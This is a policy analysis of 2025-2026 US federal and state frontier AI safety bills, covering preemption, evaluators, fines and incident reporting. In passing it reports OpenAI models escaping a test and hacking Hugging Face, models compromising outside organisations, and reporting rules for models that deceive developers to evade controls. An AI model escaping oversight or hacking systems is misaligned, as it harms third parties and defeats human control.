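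The change won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, had been concerned about the June draft but called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement republished by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge also backed it, according to Capitol Releases. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, still promised developers uniform standards instead of different rules in each state, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

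These improvements left other groups worse off. AB 2013 would probably survive the narrower clause, so startups and open-source developers lost the relief the June draft had offered them. States lost the expiry date, which section 9 omits. The bill also dropped the whistleblower protections and the $100 million a year. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

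The bill also gives the organisations that assess the largest labs immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Without this immunity, few organisations might be willing to do the work. But a victim could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

The most valuable addition for safety advocates would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing run by the department itself. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could hear only constitutional claims. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them with new findings.

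The bill would also benefit developers by barring every other official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model on these grounds. That clause might have made the export controls on Fable 5 illegal. But officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping a model away from foreign nationals.

### Anthropic's draft

The Senate draft that Stan described in September proposed a similar trade. On October 16, Politico published the confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would override state laws in roughly the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act and leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

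The main differences were in what the public would get for the override, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. H.R. 9925 sets much the same level of harm, but the two bills differ on who has to act first:

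| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | Commerce orders it, and the developer can challenge the order later | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence | They register themselves with Commerce |

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who took ten days to decide would leave people exposed to the danger for that time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would take effect at once, but a mistaken one could keep a model off the market for 45 days. At the $83 million a month used earlier, a large lab could lose up to about $125 million in sales. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the government had restricted its models in June without publishing its reasons. Like every other large lab, it also stood to gain financially from the extra step.

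The rule on evaluators is harder to defend because a lab could choose and pay its own, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by being lenient, which is also a weakness of Ball's plan for private auditors. The fee rule doesn't solve this, because an evaluator may want next year's contract. The draft would require evaluators to notify Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk, but a lenient evaluator might not find one.

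Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, criticised the weak rules for evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Narrower preemption would leave more state law in place, but the critics also wanted a stronger federal law in exchange, and the change would not make it any easier to stop a dangerous model.

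### The November proposals and the new Congress

On November 19 Trahan published a proposal that keeps stronger state laws in force. This presumably explains why the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden those laws in July, appeared by December among the bills that would not. Also on November 19, two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, proposed another bill that keeps stronger state laws. Both proposals offer states and their allies federal protection while leaving states free to go further. The burden would fall on developers, who would take on federal duties and still have to follow every stricter state law.

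The objection now comes from supporters of preemption. Londoño argued in October that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". The White House also wants preemption and can veto a bill that lacks it.

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026, and any that don't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats will control that Congress, and many of its members want stricter rules. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londoño (2026) expects the threat of a veto to produce a light-touch law. It could just as easily produce no law, which would leave state laws in force, so opponents of preemption may see little reason to compromise.

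A deadlock would still hurt safety advocates. Bullock thinks only the federal government has the money, staff and legal powers to regulate frontier AI seriously, and that it needs years to build the expertise. Without a statute, he expects more improvised decisions like the one on Fable 5. He wrote in July that doing nothing indefinitely was no longer defensible, even though he opposed the June draft as written.

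### One-to-one preemption

Bullock proposes that Congress override a state rule only where the federal law replaces it with a rule on the same subject. For example, a federal audit requirement would override state audit requirements for catastrophic risk, but not a state law on chatbots and children.

His argument starts from the weaknesses of state laws. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and he sees no realistic way for the state to demand a better one. Illinois requires audits but gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors. A federal department could set minimum standards for both frameworks and audits, so the public might be safer after the exchange. Developers would have one set of rules on each subject Congress addressed. Child-safety groups would have little reason to oppose the bill, because it would take nothing from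 them.

Bullock predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support such a bill or stay neutral. H.R. 9925 was close enough to his design to be a fair but small test of that prediction. AVERI and Public Knowledge came to accept it, but ARI didn't, so one-to-one preemption seems to reduce opposition without ending it.

The July text also shows how easily a drafter can make a ban on state rules broader than the federal rules that replace them. It stops states from requiring reports on security incidents involving any "AI model", but its own reporting duty covers only frontier models. If someone stole the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, federal law would not require the developer to report the theft, and a state could not pass a new law requiring it. Some of Anthropic's most capable models of 2026 were below the federal threshold, which Commerce could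 raise but not lower. Limiting the ban to models that the federal duty covers would close the gap, but states could then impose reporting duties on smaller developers.

The federal rules that replace state law can also fail after Congress passes them. A court might strike down the disclosure rules on free-speech grounds, or the department might never enforce them. Nothing in H.R. 9925 would end the ban on state rules if that happened. A drafter could add a clause that lifts the ban for any subject on which the federal rule stops operating. Developers would lose some certainty, but only where they no longer had a federal duty to meet.

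### Federal minimums, expiry dates and shared reports

A federal minimum lets states add stricter rules. The table compares how a federal minimum, the June draft and H.R. 9925 would each affect four invented state laws.

| State law | June draft | H.R. 9925 | Federal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Displaced | Displaced | Stays |
| Report serious incidents within 24 hours | Probably displaced | Displaced | Stays |
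| Keep chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves | Disputed | Stays | Stays |
| Publish a summary of training data, whatever the developer's size | Displaced | Probably stays | Stays |

The main weakness of one-to-one preemption is that states can't strengthen a federal rule that proves too weak. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, for example, a state that later learned this was too slow couldn't shorten it. A state could do so if the federal rule were only a minimum, but then the strictest state would often set the rule for the whole country.

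The Clean Air Act offers a compromise. California can seek federal permission to set stricter standards for new cars, and other states may copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards. An AI law could similarly allow one stricter alternative, though other states might resent having to choose between federal rules and California's.

Permanent preemption leaves states powerless while Congress is deadlocked. An expiry date shifts the burden of deadlock to developers, who have a reason to seek a new federal law once states regain their power. Trahan's office defended the June draft's three-year limit as a way to keep Congress engaged. But three years is a long time in AI. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain used earlier, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 216 over that period. States would also start late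 unless the federal law let them pass rules in advance that took effect when preemption ended.

States would give up the least protection by letting one report serve several of them, and allied countries could do the same. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive the companies' federal reports and could help enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). States could also accept a federal report without federal law overriding their own. SB 53 already lets California recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, so a developer can satisfy both by following the federal ones.

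In the earlier example, 20 state laws cost a company $6 million a year. If two-thirds of that paid for duplicate reports, a shared report would save about $4 million a year without any state repealing its law. A shared report would not help a lab if two states made incompatible demands about how to train a model. Preemption solves that problem better, but the frontier laws passed so far are mostly about reports.

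## Checking what a concession removes

Sponsors rarely get a safety bill passed without amending it. Some amendments only make the bill cheaper to comply with, while others also reduce the protection it gives (dilution). Politicians may call either kind a clarification, so a drafter needs a way to tell them apart.

### Five questions about an amendment

To test an amendment, a drafter can compare the old and new texts and ask:

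1. Do any risky models leave the bill's scope?
2. Does any duty disappear?
3. Who still checks whether developers comply?
4. Who can order a developer to correct a problem?
5. What happens to a developer that ignores the rules?

If an amendment removes no model or duty and the other three answers stay the same, it lowers cost without diluting the proposal. For example, SB 53 lets a developer put the required information about a new model in its system card, a document that large labs already tend to publish with each release. The developer writes one document instead of two, and the public gets the same information.

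An amendment that fails the test may still be worth accepting. When Wiener raised SB 53's revenue threshold to $500 million in September 2025, he exempted some companies from the bill's main duties, but probably very few. At the chip prices used earlier, training one model at 10^26 FLOP would cost a company with $500 million in revenue more than a quarter of that revenue.

Changes to definitions need the most careful reading, because a few words can remove most of a duty that the bill still appears to contain. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the same amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer that loses control of a model now has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophe follows. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls,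 but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Ten months later, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose the incident. A drafter who had checked which duty was removed in September 2025 could have foreseen this gap.

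### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took no position on any bill. It recommended "trust but verify", in which developers design their own precautions but have to disclose them, and outsiders have ways to check. To warn against secrecy, the report cited cigarette companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer.

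Newsom's choice of Li meant that one of SB 1047's most influential critics helped write the principles for its successor. Wiener announced in July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was expanding SB 53 to put those principles into law. The table compares the result with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
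|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, plus expensive fine-tuned versions | Above 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| **Main duties** | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, withhold it if the risk is unreasonable, report incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
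| **Who checks** | An outside auditor every year, and the Attorney General | The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services, with help from whistleblowers |
| **Who can order a correction** | A court, even before any harm | No official has an express power to stop a model |
| **Penalty** | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, if there is harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not there is harm |

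SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in every row of the table, but it is stronger in some other ways. SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer only after harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 allows fines for a missing framework or a broken promise. SB 53 also requires large developers to tell the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It keeps, in some form, SB 1047's incident reports, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster.

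Wiener made several of the cuts shortly before the final votes. He dropped outside audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. That fits the committee's own explanation that the changes addressed opponents' concerns.

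The whistleblower clause shows how much a late edit can remove. SB 1047 protected contractors and ordinary employees, but SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises this narrowing. An engineer outside the safety team is still protected by California's general labour law if she reports a violation of the law. She may have no protection if she reports something dangerous but legal, which is a serious gap because few of the dangers are illegal. Employees are also among the few people who could notice that a company wasn't following its framework, so the edit weakened checks on compliance too.

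Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after these amendments. It had disliked SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates" and preferred disclosure. SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and several other labs already did, and it exempted smaller companies from most of the burden. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition might tempt labs to cut back their safety programmes and publish less.

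That last argument is good, and it explains why a company might want the law to require what it already does. But a duty that costs a leading lab almost nothing probably doesn't change that lab's behaviour much either. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar point, that much of the law turns existing claims into obligations and so puts companies on more equal terms. Anthropic asked for the law to go further by requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules, although the amendments had just removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope.

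### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. She described the changes as "certain clarifications", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, but they did considerably more than clarify the bill.

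| | Text of June 2025 | Law of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Above 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety protocol, withhold models that pose certain risks, report incidents that raise the risk of critical harm within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model, report within 72 hours a narrower set of incidents, most of which involve actual harm |
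| **Who checks** | State officials with access to the full protocol, and an annual outside auditor, according to DWT | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Who can order a correction** | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The new office can write further rules, but has no express power to stop a model |
| **Maximum fine** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

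The bill's largest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had listed first among its provisions. If DWT's summary of the earlier text is right, the bill also lost its annual audit.

New York gained a regulator in return. The new office can require additional reports, for instance after a serious incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California gave no agency such a broad power, so its legislators have to pass another bill to close a gap. The New York office could close some gaps itself, although an unsympathetic governor could leave the power unused.

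New York's amendment kept the 72-hour deadline from the June text but narrowed the incidents it applies to. The new definition is nearly the same as California's, so if the law had been in force, it probably wouldn't have required anyone to report the Hugging Face hack. For the incidents it covers, the deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. The clock starts when a developer decides that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, so it can't gain time by putting off the decision.

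### Whether the fines are large enough

The smaller fines matter most for a company that treats breaking the law as a business decision. Such a company will comply only if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the state catches and fines it, F is the fine, and G is what it saves by not complying. Suppose it would save the $2 million a year used in earlier examples and has a one in five chance of paying a fine. A $1 million fine then costs it $200,000 on average, so ignoring the law pays. With a $10 million fine, the average cost is $2 million and the company breaks even.

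Real companies also worry about bad publicity, and a company that breaks several promises can face several fines. But $1 million is less than an hour's revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion a year. The New York and California cuts therefore count as dilution, even though the duties they apply to all stayed in place. A drafter who has to accept a lower maximum fine can partly offset it by raising the chance of detection. In the example, a $4 million fine with a 50 percent chance of detection has the same effect as a $10 million fine with a 20 percent chance.

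### Who pays for the regulator

New York makes large developers pay for detection. Each must file a statement identifying its main owners and pay a proportionate share of the new office's expenses, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, can owe $1,000 a day.

Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and six developers share it equally. Each pays $2 million, which is about 0.4% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.02% for a lab earning $10 billion. If the state divided the bill in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would pay a twentieth as much as the larger one. Startups below the limit and taxpayers pay nothing under either method.

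A fee also makes it harder for a hostile legislature to weaken the law by cutting the office's funding, a change that wouldn't show up in a comparison of the texts. A regulator might go easy on the companies that fund it, but this is less of a concern than it is with an auditor, because a developer can't withhold the fee or hire a different regulator.

### What companies have done to comply

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws with much of a track record, which is mixed. Bullock noted that xAI's minimal framework is enough to comply, even though Elon Musk, the company's founder, often warns that superintelligence could end humanity. The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no standard for how well it must cover them.

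The law also gives developers an incentive to promise less. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that commits to specific tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises very little. A minimum standard would fix this. New York's office might be able to set one, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal government could. The law does at least let people compare xAI's framework with its competitors' and see which company says less.

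Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the state would have no systematic way to verify what companies publish and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The narrower whistleblower clause makes those tips less dependable.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, is the fullest assessment so far. It treats the law mainly as a way to collect evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or miss their chance if they wait, and requiring companies to disclose what they know helps with both problems. But the report also says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious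 incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

Those are substantial gaps for a law meant to produce evidence. The criticism is more convincing because some of the critics had reason to defend the approach. Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, helped write the report before joining Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

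### When companies pay their own auditors

Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, requires the outside audits that Wiener gave up in California, and starts them in 2028, two years earlier than his would have begun. It also follows the California and New York disclosure rules. OpenAI endorsed the law after opposing similar efforts elsewhere, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Engine, which represents startups, warns that rules on the largest models still affect the startups that build on them.

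Of the three questions, the Illinois law most clearly passes the one about who checks compliance, but its answer may be weaker than it looks. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence. Auditors of frontier AI have barely started to agree on such standards, which financial auditors have had decades to develop. Each developer also chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives auditors the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. Bullock thinks only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit would stop developers from hiring the most lenient auditors. He considers the clause well drafted and blames the state's limited capacity to run a complex programme.

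New York's fee suggests one remedy. Developers could pay into a state fund, and an agency could assign the auditors and pay them from it. An auditor would then have no reason to please the company it was examining. The developers' costs would be about the same, but they could no longer turn down an auditor they didn't trust with their secrets. The state would therefore need to let them object to a particular firm.

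California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations. A developer that volunteers for an assessment can cite it in court if someone later sues over harm, although the assessment doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Both laws should help to build a profession capable of auditing developers, but under the five questions they add no duty for developers.

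### Whether a modest law helps or gets in the way

Supporters of modest laws argue that these laws give officials something to build on. California now has an office that receives reports, and Illinois could copy most of California's law and argue only about audits. AEI, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A rule requiring one safety test might become useless within a year, while a duty to disclose the tests a company runs would still work. AEI is more sceptical of stricter laws than the Carnegie report is.

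Critics reply that a weak law can make a stronger one less likely. Legislators have limited time, and they will tell a colleague who asks them to return to a subject that they dealt with it last year. Voters may assume that a law described as a "safety" law prevents unsafe releases. Newsom admitted that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI, but few people will have read the remark. A modest state law can also become the model for a federal one that stops states from doing more, which was ARI's main fear.

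The argument about political attention depends on whether a stronger law could have been enacted. In California it probably couldn't, since Newsom had vetoed one a year earlier. New York is less clear, because its legislature had already passed the stronger text. Legislators then dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fine by 90% without finding out whether Hochul would have vetoed the original.

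So far, SB 53 has not stopped California from revisiting AI safety rules. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI became the first major lab to ask for changes to the law. In September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked officials to study auditors stationed inside the labs, independent checks on safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and a wider definition of reportable incidents. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

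That is evidence against the claim that a modest law uses up political attention. But the pressure came from the hacks and the alarm they caused, and hardly at all from evidence SB 53 had produced. The critics have a stronger case about false reassurance. California's frontier safety law had been in force for more than six months, but it didn't require the developer to report one of the most serious known failures of control. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the same hack was reportable under the European law, though similar incidents in future may not be.

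### Enforcement and the next amendments

There seem to be no reported fines under SB 53. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then subpoenaed it for details of its models' security and risks. In his statement, Bonta spoke of companies' "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks, and the investigation may rest on laws other than SB 53. If so, it would show that the state can act against a developer without SB 53, but it would be little evidence of whether SB 53 works.

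OpenAI's proposed amendment shows why a drafter should also apply the five questions to offers of stricter rules. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. By the end of September, it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' misbehaviour, including cases where a model may only have made an online service less available. The definition OpenAI proposed in August would leave out some incidents it later thought worth reporting.

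Monitoring would also cost more than SB 53's paperwork. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites a technology executive, Darren Kimura, who thought competitors might be less able to absorb such costs. OpenAI's support is some evidence that a large lab can bear these costs, since it would have to pay them too, but not that a smaller lab can.

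In November Newsom's officials recommended that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California. Under their proposal, the state could also cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. These changes would restore most of what SB 53 dropped from SB 1047, including an outside check and someone who can order a correction.

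The recommendations could also revive the old opposition. They call for standards that "all AI companies" must follow, and read literally, that includes the startups that SB 53 spared. A bill could keep the new protections and avoid that opposition by limiting the expensive duties to large developers, as the September order did when it proposed putting auditors inside labs.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But a California law normally takes effect the January after it passes, so developers might not face the new duties until 2028, two years after SB 1047's audits would have begun. Legislators can make a law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. SB 1047 fell six votes short of two-thirds in the Assembly,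 and a sponsor who needs those votes will probably have to consider concessions again.
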